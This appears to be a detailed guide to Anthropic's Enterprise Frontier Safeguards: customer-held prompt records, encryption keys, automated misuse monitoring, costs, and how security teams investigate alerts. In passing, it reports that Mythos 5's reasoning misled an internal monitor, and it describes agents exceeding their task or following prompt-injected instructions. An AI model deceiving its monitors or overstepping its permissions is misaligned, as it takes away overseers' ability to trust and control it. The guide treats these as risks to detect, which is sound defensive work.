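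Automated systems later fetch the stored records from the bucket, decrypt them, and read them together. Anthropic describes a "rolling window of traffic", so new records enter as the oldest drop out. Anthropic warned customers that their cloud provider would bill them for reads and for egress (data leaving the cloud), so on the Claude Platform the text probably travels back to Anthropic's machines for this step. The announcement gives no limit on how long the text can stay there.

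If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they write an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer collects it from its own storage or through an API. A single summary of a side-effect report should not trigger an alert.

With all the controls on, the arrangement on the Claude Platform looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Who holds the text | Whose key protects it | Who can read it |
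|---|---|---|---|
| Claude answers | Anthropic, in memory | Nobody's, because the model needs readable text | The model and the classifiers |
| Waiting for transfer | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic's automated systems |
| In the bucket | The customer | The customer's | Staff the customer authorizes, and the monitoring |
| Monitoring | The customer, probably with a working copy at Anthropic | The customer's, until the monitoring decrypts the text | The monitoring |
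| Safety Case | The customer (the alert contains no prompts or responses) | Probably the customer's | The customer's security team |

### What is in Sealed Safety Data?

According to Pogorelec, Sealed Safety Data contains the actual inputs and outputs, not just summaries or scores. It probably also records when each request arrived and which account or API key sent it, because a monitor can rarely detect stolen logins from the text alone. Anthropic's general documentation doesn't list these fields or specify a file format.

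"Sealed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Anthropic encrypts the record, protects it against later changes, or both. The difference matters to the drug company's investigators, who will receive an alert without any prompts and will want to look up the originals. They can probably do so, since Stripe said in its statement for the September announcement that it expected its own security controls to govern how its logs are accessed and reviewed.

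The customer probably has to keep the data for about 30 days. Anthropic did not say how long the rolling window is when it announced EFS, but the default rule for Covered Models is 30 days, and Amazon uses the same period for automated monitoring on Bedrock. A company that plans to delete records sooner should get Anthropic's agreement first.

### Text that never reaches the bucket

EFS covers requests to the main Claude API, but some features of that API store data in other ways. If the analyst's software uploads the patient report through the Files API, which lets a program store a document and refer to it later, Anthropic keeps the file until someone deletes it or it expires. If Claude runs code to analyze the report, Anthropic can keep data from that session for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features under EFS, so a request can succeed even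 though EFS doesn't cover part of its data.

Smaller traces remain even with features that EFS does cover. A program can ask Claude to answer in a fixed format, such as one field for the medicine and another for the symptom. Anthropic may cache the description of that format for up to 24 hours after its last use. This is harmless if the field names are generic, but less so if one contains a patient's name. When Claude fetches a web page, the page's publisher may log the address Claude requested.

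EFS ZDR applies only after the company's setup takes effect. As far as Anthropic's documentation shows, turning it on doesn't move older records into the customer's bucket.

### The three controls

The drug company turned on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. These protect against different things, and the company could have chosen only some of them.

Customer-owned storage limits the damage from a break-in or a mistake at Anthropic, because each company using EFS stores its own text. Under the 30-day default, Anthropic holds recent text from many companies, which makes its storage an attractive target. With EFS, Anthropic would probably also have less to hand over if a court ordered it to produce a customer's prompts, since it would have no archive to search.

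EFS still carries some risk because, unlike Legacy ZDR, it requires an archive. The archive is stored in the drug company's cloud account, so anyone who breaks into that account with enough permissions can read weeks of prompts. For a company with weak cloud security, leaving the record with Anthropic might be safer.

The customer can also delete the record or withdraw the monitoring system's permission to read it. Either way, the automated systems lose the history they need to compare requests. The system is meant to catch stolen logins, but an attacker with a stolen administrator login could do this first and then misuse Claude with only the real-time filters in the way. Companies can reduce this risk by having different people control the bucket and manage access to Claude.

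It isn't clear whether Claude would keep answering after such a cut-off, and Anthropic's general documentation on retention doesn't cover that case. The API ordinarily refuses requests to Covered Models from a workspace without the required retention, so a similar refusal would make sense here.

### What happens when a customer withdraws its key

A customer-managed key lets the drug company shut off access to stored text without deleting it. The provider encrypts the text with a data key, and the company's own key then encrypts, or "wraps", that data key. Each time Anthropic's system needs to read the text, it must request that the company's key service unwrap the data key. If the service denies the request, the system can't decrypt the text.

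According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer can keep its encryption key with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the customer disables the key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the protected data within about an hour. The delay exists because Anthropic's systems temporarily cache unwrapped keys instead of requesting them each time. Requests already in progress may still succeed during that hour.

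Deleting the key is far more drastic, because Anthropic can't recover the data afterwards. If the same key protects the bucket, the customer's own investigators lose the record too. In June, Anthropic warned that disabling a key also made the data permanently inaccessible. It now gives that warning only for deletion, so disabling looks like the right choice for a customer that wants to pause access.

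These rules cover data that Anthropic stores. They still matter under EFS because a company can use its own key without using its own bucket. Anthropic then stores the encrypted record, and the company can make it unreadable by withdrawing the key. A company that uses its own bucket can encrypt the files there too, and withdrawing that key should stop the monitoring in much the same way.

The customer's key protects only what Anthropic writes after the key takes effect. In June, Anthropic also excluded data with a lifetime of less than 24 hours. If that exclusion still applies, and if Anthropic passes prompts on to the bucket within a day, the key may not protect the text while it waits for transfer. The key also can't block the monitoring itself, since EFS works only if the customer lets the monitoring use the key.

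### Review without Anthropic's staff

With fully automated review, Anthropic's reviewers can't open the patient report even if a classifier flags it. Human review has its own setting, "Anthropic Human Review", which Anthropic mentions turning off separately from EFS ZDR. So a company could presumably prevent reviewers from reading its staff's prompts while Anthropic still stored them. That would solve the problem with the patient report, but the company would still have to list Anthropic as a firm that stores its data.

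The customer gives up some help in return. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that human review of flags "still adds value" by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic and its cloud partners don't use the stored content to train models or classifiers. This helps confidentiality, but a false alarm about a side-effect report won't directly train the classifier not to flag similar reports.

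### Can Anthropic still keep a copy?

Anthropic probably keeps a copy of prompts and responses in some cases. It reserves the right to keep flagged text for up to two years and makes no exception for EFS ZDR. That seems to conflict with its promise that no copy remains after transfer.

Both statements could be true if they describe different stages. The real-time classifiers might flag a prompt while Anthropic still has it, and Anthropic might then keep it. The later monitoring of the bucket would send flags only to the customer. This is a guess, and a company that handles patient data should ask Anthropic to confirm it in the contract.

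A customer-managed key doesn't rule out such a copy either. Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, which describes how customers can see when the company's staff view their content, explains that Anthropic sometimes preserves severely harmful content for an investigation. Anthropic re-encrypts that content with a key other than the customer's, so the customer can't stop the investigation by withdrawing its key. Usually a human has reviewed the content first, but an automated system can also start the preservation. The customer then sees a record of it in its activity feed.

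This is a reasonable safety measure. If a company's employee were using Claude to plan an attack, a key that let the company destroy all the evidence would be a serious weakness. But it also means that Anthropic can keep data without the customer's involvement even when the customer holds the keys, at least for text that Anthropic stores. *Access Transparency* doesn't say whether Anthropic could take such a copy from a customer's own bucket.

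### Who runs the monitoring?

Where prompts and responses go, and who can read them, depends on where the customer buys Claude. Anthropic runs the Claude Platform and the version sold through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Google runs the Google-managed version. For these two, Pogorelec reports that the entire data flow stays within the cloud company's environment.

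| Platform | Who runs the monitoring under EFS | Whose staff may read flagged text under the 30-day default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google's |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not available yet | Anthropic's |

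If the drug company already keeps its research data with Amazon, Bedrock is the simpler choice. The company has to trust Amazon's software with the prompts, but it already trusts Amazon with much of its data. On the Claude Platform, it has to trust both Anthropic's software and the cloud company that runs the bucket.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, a Bedrock customer without EFS who wants to use Fable 5.2 must choose a setting that lets AWS staff review the retained text. An older setting that permits sharing with the model's maker still exists, but AWS doesn't currently share anything under it. AWS's documents differ on how much its staff may read. *Data retention* allows review of any request to these models, while an early November version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged.

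Bedrock customers may also be at different stages of the change. In early November, AWS offered plain ZDR until 31 December 2026 to customers eligible for EFS. It still described customer-owned buckets and keys as planned features then, a few weeks before the beta opened on Bedrock. After 31 December, AWS plans to retain all traffic to these models for up to 30 days for automated analysis. An eligible Bedrock customer with plain ZDR in December may therefore have no stored record and no monitoring across requests.

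The location of the data can also be a problem. If a Bedrock customer lets AWS process requests in several regions, AWS stores the retained text in whichever region handled the request. With EFS, the customer can choose where its bucket is, but that choice doesn't determine where the monitoring reads the text. A European company with rules about data leaving the EU should ask where the text is stored and where it is read.

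Google's default differs more from EFS. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for Claude's Fable and Mythos models for up to 30 days, and customer-managed keys don't cover those logs. Authorized Google employees may assess flagged prompts. Google also tells users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic tells them that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Perhaps Anthropic's systems can examine the data without moving it, but the two companies should explain this more clearly. EFS would be a larger improvement on Google Cloud than on Bedrock because it adds customer keys, excludes Google's staff and keeps the data flow inside Google's environment.

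Splitting the monitoring among three companies makes it harder to catch attackers who spread their work over several accounts. If a thief uses one stolen login on the Claude Platform and another on Bedrock, Anthropic's monitoring would cover half of the activity and Amazon's would cover the other half. The companies could connect the two by sharing warning signs that contain no prompts, such as the thief's network address, but Anthropic didn't describe such an exchange when it announced EFS. It also didn't say whether its own systems compare records across customers' buckets or only look for patterns within each one.

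### What can the audit logs prove?

A customer can check the bucket's logs to see when the monitoring system fetched a file, and its key service's log to see when Anthropic used the key. Eligible organizations can also use Access Transparency, which records each time an Anthropic employee views their prompts or responses.

Anthropic's systems cache keys for short periods, so one use of a key may cover several reads. Anthropic warns that a person opening a conversation won't necessarily produce a separate entry in the key log. The log is more useful for spotting unusual patterns, such as heavy use of the key on a day when the company's staff hardly used Claude.

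Access Transparency entries are more specific, giving the time of the view, the message, the Anthropic team responsible and the reason, though not the employee's name. Anthropic allows only two reasons for viewing content, a safety investigation or an incident affecting the customer. If the drug company saves the message IDs that the API returns, it can work out which patient report someone opened. Entries can take up to two business days to appear, so the company can't use the feed to stop a review in progress.

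Anthropic is also testing a signed version of this log. Customers can check the signatures on their own machines, which should expose any attempt to remove or alter an entry, including by Anthropic. They can't use the log to find a view that was never recorded, because Anthropic's internal tools create the entries. Customers still have to trust that every tool that can show their text also records the view.

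None of these records shows what the automated systems do with the text. Access Transparency deliberately leaves out automated processing. Anthropic says an empty feed means that no human there has viewed the content, though software may have processed it. The bucket's log can show that a program collected the patient report at 3 a.m., but not whether the program deleted its working copy, compared the report with another company's data or kept a summary.

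Proving that would take something like an independent audit of the monitoring software, or hardware that signs a statement of which program it is running. Neither is among the three controls Anthropic announced. For now, the customer relies on Anthropic's word and the contract for this part of the system.

Customers who use Claude through Bedrock or Google's own Claude service can't use Anthropic's Access Transparency, so they must get any similar records from the cloud company. Google Cloud applies its own access transparency service to the logs it keeps under the default rule. AWS's "zero operator access" design for Bedrock is meant to keep its employees away from customers' content, but AWS makes exceptions for abuse detection. One exception lets AWS store and review images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material. AWS doesn't exempt EFS customers from this exception,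 so the promise that no cloud employee can review their content probably has at least this limit.

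## What must a customer set up, pay for and give up?

Once Anthropic approves a company for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the company has to set up its own storage. The storage costs roughly $20 a month for a company that spends $8,000 a day on Claude, and staff time costs far more. The company loses some API features, including batch processing.

### Getting approved

A company that buys Claude directly applies through Anthropic's request form or asks its account team. The form lists no eligibility criteria, so a company can't tell in advance whether it qualifies. Companies that already have zero data retention (ZDR) probably have the best chance, since Anthropic designed EFS around their objections.

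On Amazon Bedrock, customers request ZDR through their AWS account team or AWS Support. AWS and the model's maker evaluate each account and each model separately, so approval for Fable 5.1 may not extend to Fable 5.2, and a bank with separate AWS accounts for testing and live work should ask about both accounts. Eligible customers should also have their own bucket working by 31 December 2026, when AWS plans to end plain ZDR.

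Google Cloud also refers customers to their account team, and warns that opting out of its logging may be impossible for some features.

EFS is optional. By default, Anthropic holds the record of prompts and responses, and a company can leave it there. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) incorrectly reports that companies using Mythos and Fable must keep this record on their own servers for 30 days instead of in Anthropic's cloud.

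### Choosing a setting for each workspace

On the Claude Platform, an administrator can give different workspaces different settings:

| Setting | Can the workspace use Fable 5.2? | Who stores the text? | Who must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy ZDR | Only if Anthropic expressly authorizes it | Nobody | Anthropic |
| 30-day retention | Yes | Anthropic | The company's administrator |
| EFS ZDR | Yes | The customer | Anthropic |

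A law firm may not need EFS if it splits its work between two workspaces. It could keep its client files in a Legacy ZDR workspace, using a Claude model that isn't on the Covered Models list, and use Fable 5.2 in a second workspace, with 30-day retention, to write code for its public website.

Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* gives the steps for 30-day retention:

1. Create a new workspace if the company has only the default one, which always follows the organization's setting.
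2. Sign in to the Claude Console, the website for managing API accounts, as an Admin, Owner or Primary Owner. Other members can see the setting but can't change it.
3. Open the Data retention page, choose the workspace, select "Standard data retention (30-day retention)" and save.
4. Accept the terms in the box that appears. Retention stays off until someone does.

The change applies to new requests right away, or in rare cases within an hour. Existing API keys keep working, and Anthropic doesn't start storing anything from earlier requests. The administrator can switch back unless the workspace uses a customer-managed key.

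If a workspace doesn't qualify for a Covered Model, the API rejects the request as invalid (error 400), with the message that "your organization or workspace must have data retention enabled". The message doesn't mention EFS, so a developer who sees it might ask for 30-day retention at Anthropic even if their company's contracts forbid it. According to Anthropic, developers using Claude Code may not see the message, because the Fable models are either missing from the menu or disabled there.

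On Bedrock, a customer without EFS has to choose a mode that permits review by AWS staff, and at launch it could do this only through the API. The choice applies to a single AWS region, so a program that works in Virginia may fail in Frankfurt. A company can also write an AWS policy that forbids every mode except ZDR across all its accounts, which stops a developer from agreeing to human review on the company's behalf.

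### Setting up EFS itself

Once approved, the customer creates a bucket in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, depending on where it uses Claude. It then sets the access rules, turns on audit logging and decides whether to use its own encryption key, according to Pogorelec. In September, Anthropic also promised support for Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage, which will presumably arrive with Foundry.

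Attaching a key to a workspace is the hardest choice to reverse. The customer can't remove or replace the key afterward, but can rotate it (change the secret value while keeping the same key). Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, a guide to using a key held in Amazon's key service, recommends starting with a new workspace because older data stays under Anthropic's key. A customer that regrets the decision can also abandon the new workspace without disturbing its others.

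When a company that gets customer-managed keys through EFS attaches its first key, it also turns on Access Transparency, which logs when Anthropic staff view content. Organizations with this log can't call Claude directly from a web page in a user's browser. ZDR customers already have that restriction, but a company coming from standard retention may have to rebuild its web tools so that requests go through its own server.

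Administrators should also wait until EFS is active before they let staff use Fable 5.2. If a developer tries the model earlier in a Legacy ZDR workspace, the request should return an error, but in a workspace with 30-day retention it succeeds and Anthropic stores the text.

### Which products work with EFS?

In September, Anthropic promised EFS for seven products. The beta that Pogorelec described on 25 November included four of them:

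| Product | Promised in September | In the November beta |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry | Yes | Coming soon |
| Claude Code | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Claude Enterprise | Yes | Not listed |

Despite its absence, Claude Code probably works with EFS on the four platforms in the beta. Anthropic explains that Claude Code follows the workspace's data rules when programmers use it with an API key, and the platform's retention setting when they use it on Bedrock or Google Cloud.

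For companies that get Claude Code through Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's subscription for large organizations, only Anthropic can turn on ZDR, under a separate offering. Anthropic refers these companies to its Covered Models policy for access to the Fable models and describes no EFS setup. The Claude chat app in the same subscription uses standard retention. A bank whose lawyers want to use Fable 5.2 under EFS to discuss a secret merger would apparently need a tool built on the API instead of the chat app.

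In early December, Anthropic still listed EFS features only for the main Claude API, so customers on other platforms have to check each feature with their provider. In September, Anthropic aimed to make EFS broadly available by the end of fall. With a few weeks of fall left, it is still a beta for approved organizations.

Anthropic also said in September that it was working to support other companies' products built on Claude. Until it does, a company that uses Fable only through another supplier's software depends on what that supplier has arranged.

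### Which features does a customer lose?

A basic API request contains everything Claude needs, including the earlier messages in the conversation. Once Claude has answered and the record has reached the customer's bucket, Anthropic doesn't need to keep a copy, because the monitoring uses the customer's copy. Other features are stateful, meaning they work only if Anthropic keeps data between requests. For example, a company using batch processing submits thousands of requests together and collects the answers later, so Anthropic has to hold both in the meantime. EFS moves the monitoring record to the customer, but Anthropic still holds the working data these features need.

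Anthropic lists these limits for the main API:

| Feature | What it does | Under EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Runs many requests in the background | The API refuses new batches |
| Claude Managed Agents | Runs long agent tasks on Anthropic's service | Sessions don't run |
| Structured outputs | Makes Claude answer in a fixed format | Off for Covered Models if the customer uses its own key |
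| Message threads | Saves the developer from resending the whole conversation | The API blocks some requests |
| Code execution | Lets Claude run programs | Outside EFS; Anthropic keeps data for up to 30 days |
| Files API | Stores documents for later requests | Outside EFS; Anthropic keeps files until deletion or expiry |
| Agent Skills, MCP connector | Give Claude reusable instructions and connections to outside tools | Outside EFS; standard retention |

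Anthropic also blocks batches and Managed Agents for customers whose only change is to switch off human review, so storage may not be the whole reason for the block. Perhaps Anthropic relies on its reviewers to catch misuse of these two products, but it gives no reason in its retention documentation.

A company that switches on every EFS control loses structured outputs on Fable 5.2. The cause is probably technical, since Anthropic may be unable to encrypt the cached description of the format with the customer's key. The company can still describe the format in the prompt and check each answer with its own software, but Claude will sometimes get the format wrong.

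Some of the other features also have substitutes. A developer can put a PDF directly in the request instead of uploading it through the Files API. Claude's memory, command-line and text-editing tools all run on the customer's own machines, so a company can build its own agents instead of using Managed Agents, though this takes more engineering work. Anthropic allows a self-hosted version of Managed Agents, in which the customer stores the transcripts, under Legacy ZDR but not under EFS.

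### Requests that succeed when they shouldn't

Features that the API doesn't block, such as code execution and the Files API, are riskier than a refused batch, which is inconvenient but doesn't send data to the wrong place.

Versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools labeled 20260209 or later filter their results by running code, which puts them outside EFS by default. A programmer who updates either tool could change where the company's data goes without noticing. A single setting turns the filtering off.

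Anthropic could block such requests, as it already does for most uncovered features when a healthcare company uses the version of the API built for US health privacy law. When a Legacy ZDR customer uses an uncovered feature, Anthropic treats this as the customer's choice to exclude that data from the arrangement. That is fair to an administrator who has read the terms, but many programmers won't have read them. A company should probably send all its Claude traffic through an internal server that rejects uncovered features.

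Such a server can't stop an employee from signing in to Claude Code with a personal account, which ZDR doesn't cover. A company using EFS should also turn on Anthropic's settings that restrict logins to the company's organization.

Programs that use batches will stop working, and their owners have to send those requests through the ordinary API, where they presumably count toward the ordinary rate limits. This complicates Anthropic's September statement that the EFS controls don't change "model behavior, API pricing, or rate limits". The statement is true of the model, since Fable 5.2 gives the same kind of answers at the same price per token.

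A company moving from 30-day retention to EFS may also lose a discount. Anthropic has traditionally charged half price for batches, and the company would give that up if the discount applies to Fable 5.2. Customers coming from Legacy ZDR lose less, because that arrangement never included batches.

### What does it cost?

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS. The customer's cloud provider charges for storage, writes, reads and egress.

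Suppose a company sends and receives one billion tokens of text a day. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 4 GB a day, or 120 GB over 30 days. Suppose also that EFS writes 50,000 files a day and that the monitoring reads each file out of the cloud once. The prices below are assumptions, typical of US list prices for ordinary cloud storage:

| Item | Amount per month | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
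| Storage | 120 GB | $0.023 per GB | $2.76 |
| Writes | 1.5 million | $0.005 per 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Reads | 1.5 million | $0.0004 per 1,000 | $0.60 |
| Egress | 120 GB | $0.09 per GB | $10.80 |
| **Total** | | | **$21.66** |

At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, the same traffic costs $8,000 a day, or $240,000 over 30 days. The real figure would probably be higher because output tokens cost five times as much, though discounts for repeated input could lower it. Storage adds less than 0.01% to the $240,000.

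Several things could raise the storage bill:

- **Repeated reading.** If the monitoring reads the full 30 days of data again every day, egress rises to 3,600 GB and costs $324 a month. Anthropic described a rolling window in September but not how often its systems read it. Customers on Bedrock or the Google-managed service may avoid most of this charge because the data stays within the provider's environment.
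- **Smaller files.** With 500,000 writes a day instead of 50,000, writing costs $75 a month.
- **Images.** A one-megabyte image might count as 1,500 tokens, which would take up only about 6 kilobytes as text. A company that sends mostly images could pay around $2,000 a month.
- **Longer storage.** A bank that keeps every record for seven years would eventually hold about 10,000 GB, at $235 a month.

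Even the most expensive of these costs less than 1% of what the company pays for tokens. Losing the batch discount could cost much more. If the company could have run a quarter of its tokens through half-price batches, losing that discount would cost it $1,000 a day.

Staff time is also expensive. At an assumed $100 an hour, 40 hours of setup work costs $4,000, about as much as 15 years of storage in the basic example. Spending an hour each working day on alerts adds about $2,100 a month.

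Setup is a heavier burden for small companies because it takes almost as much work when there is less traffic. A company with a hundredth of this traffic would pay about 20 cents a month for storage and $2,400 for tokens, so the same 40 hours of setup would cost more than a month of using Claude.

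## What does a security team receive, and how does it investigate?

When Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) detects a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The alert contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team has to open the stored conversations to find out what happened. Even very accurate monitoring could produce mostly false alerts, because real misuse is rare in an ordinary company's traffic.

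### What is in a Safety Case?

In EFS, a "safety case" is a record of something suspicious that a person needs to look into. Elsewhere in AI safety, the term usually means a written argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Pogorelec doesn't list the fields of a case, and neither did Anthropic in September. Anthropic has separate documentation for EFS, and an approved customer should check the case format there before writing software that depends on it.

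A useful case has to identify the account or API key, the period, the kind of misuse suspected and the stored records that led to the alert. The link to the records matters most, because an investigator given only a key and a date would have to read everything sent with that key that day, including confidential text unrelated to the alert.

Leaving the text out makes sense because more people can usually see alerts than should see the conversations. Dozens of analysts, some at an outside firm, may be able to read a company's SIEM. The security company eSentire, for example, sells round-the-clock monitoring of Claude activity, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. If a Safety Case quoted a lawyer's question about a secret merger, all the analysts could see it. The SIEM would also hold a second copy of the question, which the bucket's access rules wouldn't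 cover.

Sorting alerts takes longer under EFS. An analyst can often tell from a glance at the text that an alert is harmless, but someone with permission has to open the bucket first.

A case can also be sensitive even if it doesn't quote the conversation. "Possible biological weapons work" next to an employee's name is a serious accusation, and a paraphrased prompt could reveal the merger. Companies should probably limit who can read the cases as well as the conversations.

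### How does a case reach the team?

The security team has to collect each case from the customer's storage or through an API, although Anthropic wrote in September that signals go "directly to customers". If the customer connects neither the storage nor the API to its own systems, its alerts may go unread.

Cloud storage services can notify a program when a new file arrives, and the program can pass the case to the SIEM. With the API, a program would typically check for new cases every few minutes. Storage is probably easier for a company that already collects other logs from it. Either way, the company should copy cases to the SIEM quickly, because an attacker who controls its cloud account might delete them from the bucket.

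The SIEM can then match a case with other events. Suppose a case about an API key arrives an hour after the engineer who manages that key apparently logged in from a new country. The security team might leave either event alone until Monday, but the two together justify waking someone up.

Many companies can already put other Claude records in the same place. The monitoring company Datadog has a connector that collects administrator activity, logins and changes to API keys from the Claude Platform. A company with a connector like this may need a separate one for Safety Cases.

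Amazon and Google run their own monitoring, so a company that uses Claude on several platforms may receive cases from several operators. It should test whether the cases arrive in the same format.

### What does the monitoring look for?

Anthropic and Pogorelec between them name four kinds of behavior:

- attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, such as tools for breaking into other companies' systems
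- attempts to develop offensive biological capabilities
- signs that someone has stolen or leaked a login or an API key
- AI agents that go beyond what their users intended

This list may be incomplete, because Anthropic introduced its examples with "including". It mentioned fraud as a typical abuse of AI models but didn't say EFS looks for it. It also didn't mention distillation, which Fable's real-time filters cover.

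EFS doesn't appear to look for ordinary breaches of company policy, such as an employee pasting a customer list into Claude, so a company that worries about these needs other software. Many products check Claude Enterprise chats for sensitive data through Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives security tools access to Claude records. But the API doesn't provide prompts or responses from the Claude Platform, so the company would have to scan its own bucket or check the text before sending it.

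A security team will find some of these alerts much easier to judge than others. It can check a suspected key theft against its own records. An alert about biology at a vaccine maker may require a biologist, and the security team probably doesn't have one. To judge an alert about an agent, the team needs to know what the user allowed the agent to do. The monitoring covers the instructions in the conversation, but not the email in which a manager approved a test on an internal database.

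### Working through an alert

The following example is invented. An insurer uses Claude Fable 5.2 to summarize claims. The program runs under a service account, meaning an account for software and not for a person. Its API key normally sends about 3,000 requests each weekday from one data center, and none on weekends. On Monday at 9 a.m., an analyst opens this Safety Case:

| Item | Invented content |
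|---|---|
| Suspected behavior | Stolen credential, offensive cyber activity |
| Account | The claims program's service account |
| Period | Saturday, 1:00 to 4:30 a.m. |
| Linked records | 412 requests, listed by ID |

The team then does the following:

1. **Confirm the account.** The analyst finds the engineer responsible for the claims program and asks whether anyone changed its schedule. She phones, because an attacker might be reading the engineer's email. If the engineer could be a suspect, she asks his manager instead. In this case, the engineer says that no job should have run on Saturday.

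2. **Read the linked conversations.** Claims contain medical details, so only two people on the team may open the bucket. One of them looks up the 412 records by their IDs, and the bucket's audit log records that he did so. The requests ask about a retailer's login system and have nothing to do with insurance. He saves a protected copy, because the originals may disappear after about 30 days.

3. **Compare with other logs.** The claims program saves the ID of every response it receives. None of the 412 IDs are in its log, because the responses went to someone else's software. The analyst also checks Anthropic's Activity Feed, which records events such as the creation of API keys and changes to workspaces. Anthropic keeps this feed for six years, so she can trace an old key to the person who created it.

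4. **Revoke the key.** The engineer creates a new key for the claims program and disables the old one. The team finds the old key in a code repository that a contractor had accidentally made public, and it replaces the other passwords stored there.

5. **Record the finding.** The analyst writes down what happened, who read which conversations, when the old key stopped working and how the team reached its conclusion.

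Once the engineer confirms that no job ran on Saturday, the insurer should revoke the key immediately, before reading the conversations. The stored records remain in the bucket, so the team loses no evidence. The claims program may stop for an hour, but that is much better than letting a thief keep using the key. The decision is harder if the engineer isn't sure and the program does something urgent, such as sorting emergency calls.

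Before the first alert, a company should decide who may open the bucket on a weekend. If it uses the Claude Platform, it should also arrange access to the Compliance API, which supplies the Activity Feed, through Anthropic's sales team.

The third and fourth steps can take more work on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic explains that Claude Code uses the company's cloud credentials there. Depending on its permissions, a stolen credential might also give the thief access to databases and servers, so the team would need to check Amazon's logs for everything else the thief did.

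### Thief, insider, agent or tester?

Several explanations could fit an alert about cyberattacks, and they call for different responses:

| Explanation | Stored conversations | Other logs | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Work unrelated to the account's purpose | An unfamiliar network, and no matching activity in the company's own program | Revoke the key |
| Insider | Misuse mixed with the employee's normal work | The employee's usual laptop and login | Save the evidence and call the company's lawyers |
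| Errant agent | A harmless task, followed by steps nobody requested | A normal start, then attempts to reach systems outside the task | Stop the agent and reduce its permissions |
| Authorized security testing | Attack techniques aimed at approved targets | A test plan with the same dates, account and targets | Close the case |

A thief who uses malware to control an employee's laptop can look identical to an insider, because the requests come from that machine under the employee's name. Claude's records won't show which of them made the requests, but the company may know, for example, that the employee was on a plane at the time. Security teams therefore have good reason not to accuse anyone based on a Safety Case alone.

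An agent may also misbehave because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them when it reads the text. The investigator should look for such instructions in the stored input from just before the agent's behavior changed. If they are there, the company has to deal with an attacker as well as a badly controlled agent.

The agent's explanation is less reliable evidence than its actions. In Anthropic's July incidents, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled even the company's internal monitor, so an investigator should first check which commands the agent ran and what they did. Anthropic is testing an export in the OpenTelemetry format, a common standard for timed records of what software does. Customers can use the export under EFS and compare its records with the conversation.

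Authorized testing is probably the easiest kind of false alarm to prepare for. A company can give its testers a separate workspace and keep a list of approved tests. It should still review alerts from that workspace, because otherwise a thief could use a stolen key there unnoticed. Testers can also make mistakes, such as attacking a supplier's server that wasn't part of the plan.

### How many alerts would be false?

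Suppose a company runs 200,000 Claude sessions a week and two of them are real misuse. If the monitoring detects 90% of misuse, it produces an average of 1.8 real alerts a week. The number of false alerts depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are real:

precision = real alerts / (real alerts + false alerts)

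The table assumes that each alert takes half an hour to check:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per week | Real alerts per week | Precision | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8% | 51 hours |
| 0.01% | 20 | 1.8 | 8.3% | 11 hours |
| 0.001% | 2 | 1.8 | 47% | 2 hours |

When the monitoring flags only 0.05% of harmless sessions, about 98 of every 100 alerts are still false. Checking the alerts would take more than one full-time employee. After closing fifty false alerts, an analyst may close a real one without reading it properly.

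Reducing false alarms would improve precision more than catching more incidents would. Precision is currently 1.8%. It would rise to only 2.0% if the monitoring caught both incidents every week instead of 90% of them, but halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 3.5%.

The example treats each session separately, but EFS looks for patterns across requests and may judge whole accounts. Suppose a thief is using one of the company's 2,000 accounts. With the same 90% detection rate and a 0.05% false-alarm rate per account, the company would expect about one false alert and 0.9 real ones, a precision of 47%. But a false-alarm rate that low would be harder to achieve, because an account produces far more traffic than a session and so has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

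The company can also use its own logs to sort the alerts. Suppose its programs' logs have no record of the suspicious requests in 80% of real cases but only 2% of false ones. At the 0.05% rate, selecting the alerts with no matching record would pick out 1.4 real alerts and two false ones a week, raising precision from 1.8% to 42%. The SIEM could automatically put those alerts at the top of the list. The team would still have to check the others, because an insider or an errant agent uses the company's own programs, so their requests would appear in the logs.

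Because the customer's own staff check the alerts, the false-alarm rate has a direct effect on how many people the customer needs.

### What are the real numbers?

Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor Pogorelec's report on the beta gives a detection rate, false-alarm rate, severity levels or alert delivery time for EFS. A company therefore can't tell from them whether to expect two hours of work a week or more than fifty.

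Delivery time matters most when a thief is still active. The thief in the insurer's case sent about 118 requests an hour. If he had continued until the analyst opened the case on Monday morning, 56 hours after he started, he would have sent about 6,600. Faster monitoring would help only if someone at the insurer was on duty over the weekend.

None of the customers quoted in the announcement or in Pogorelec's report describes handling a real alert. One executive in the announcement liked having control over what happens after a detection, but made the comment before the rollout. The lack of accounts isn't very surprising, since the beta was less than two weeks old in early December and companies rarely disclose that their keys were stolen.

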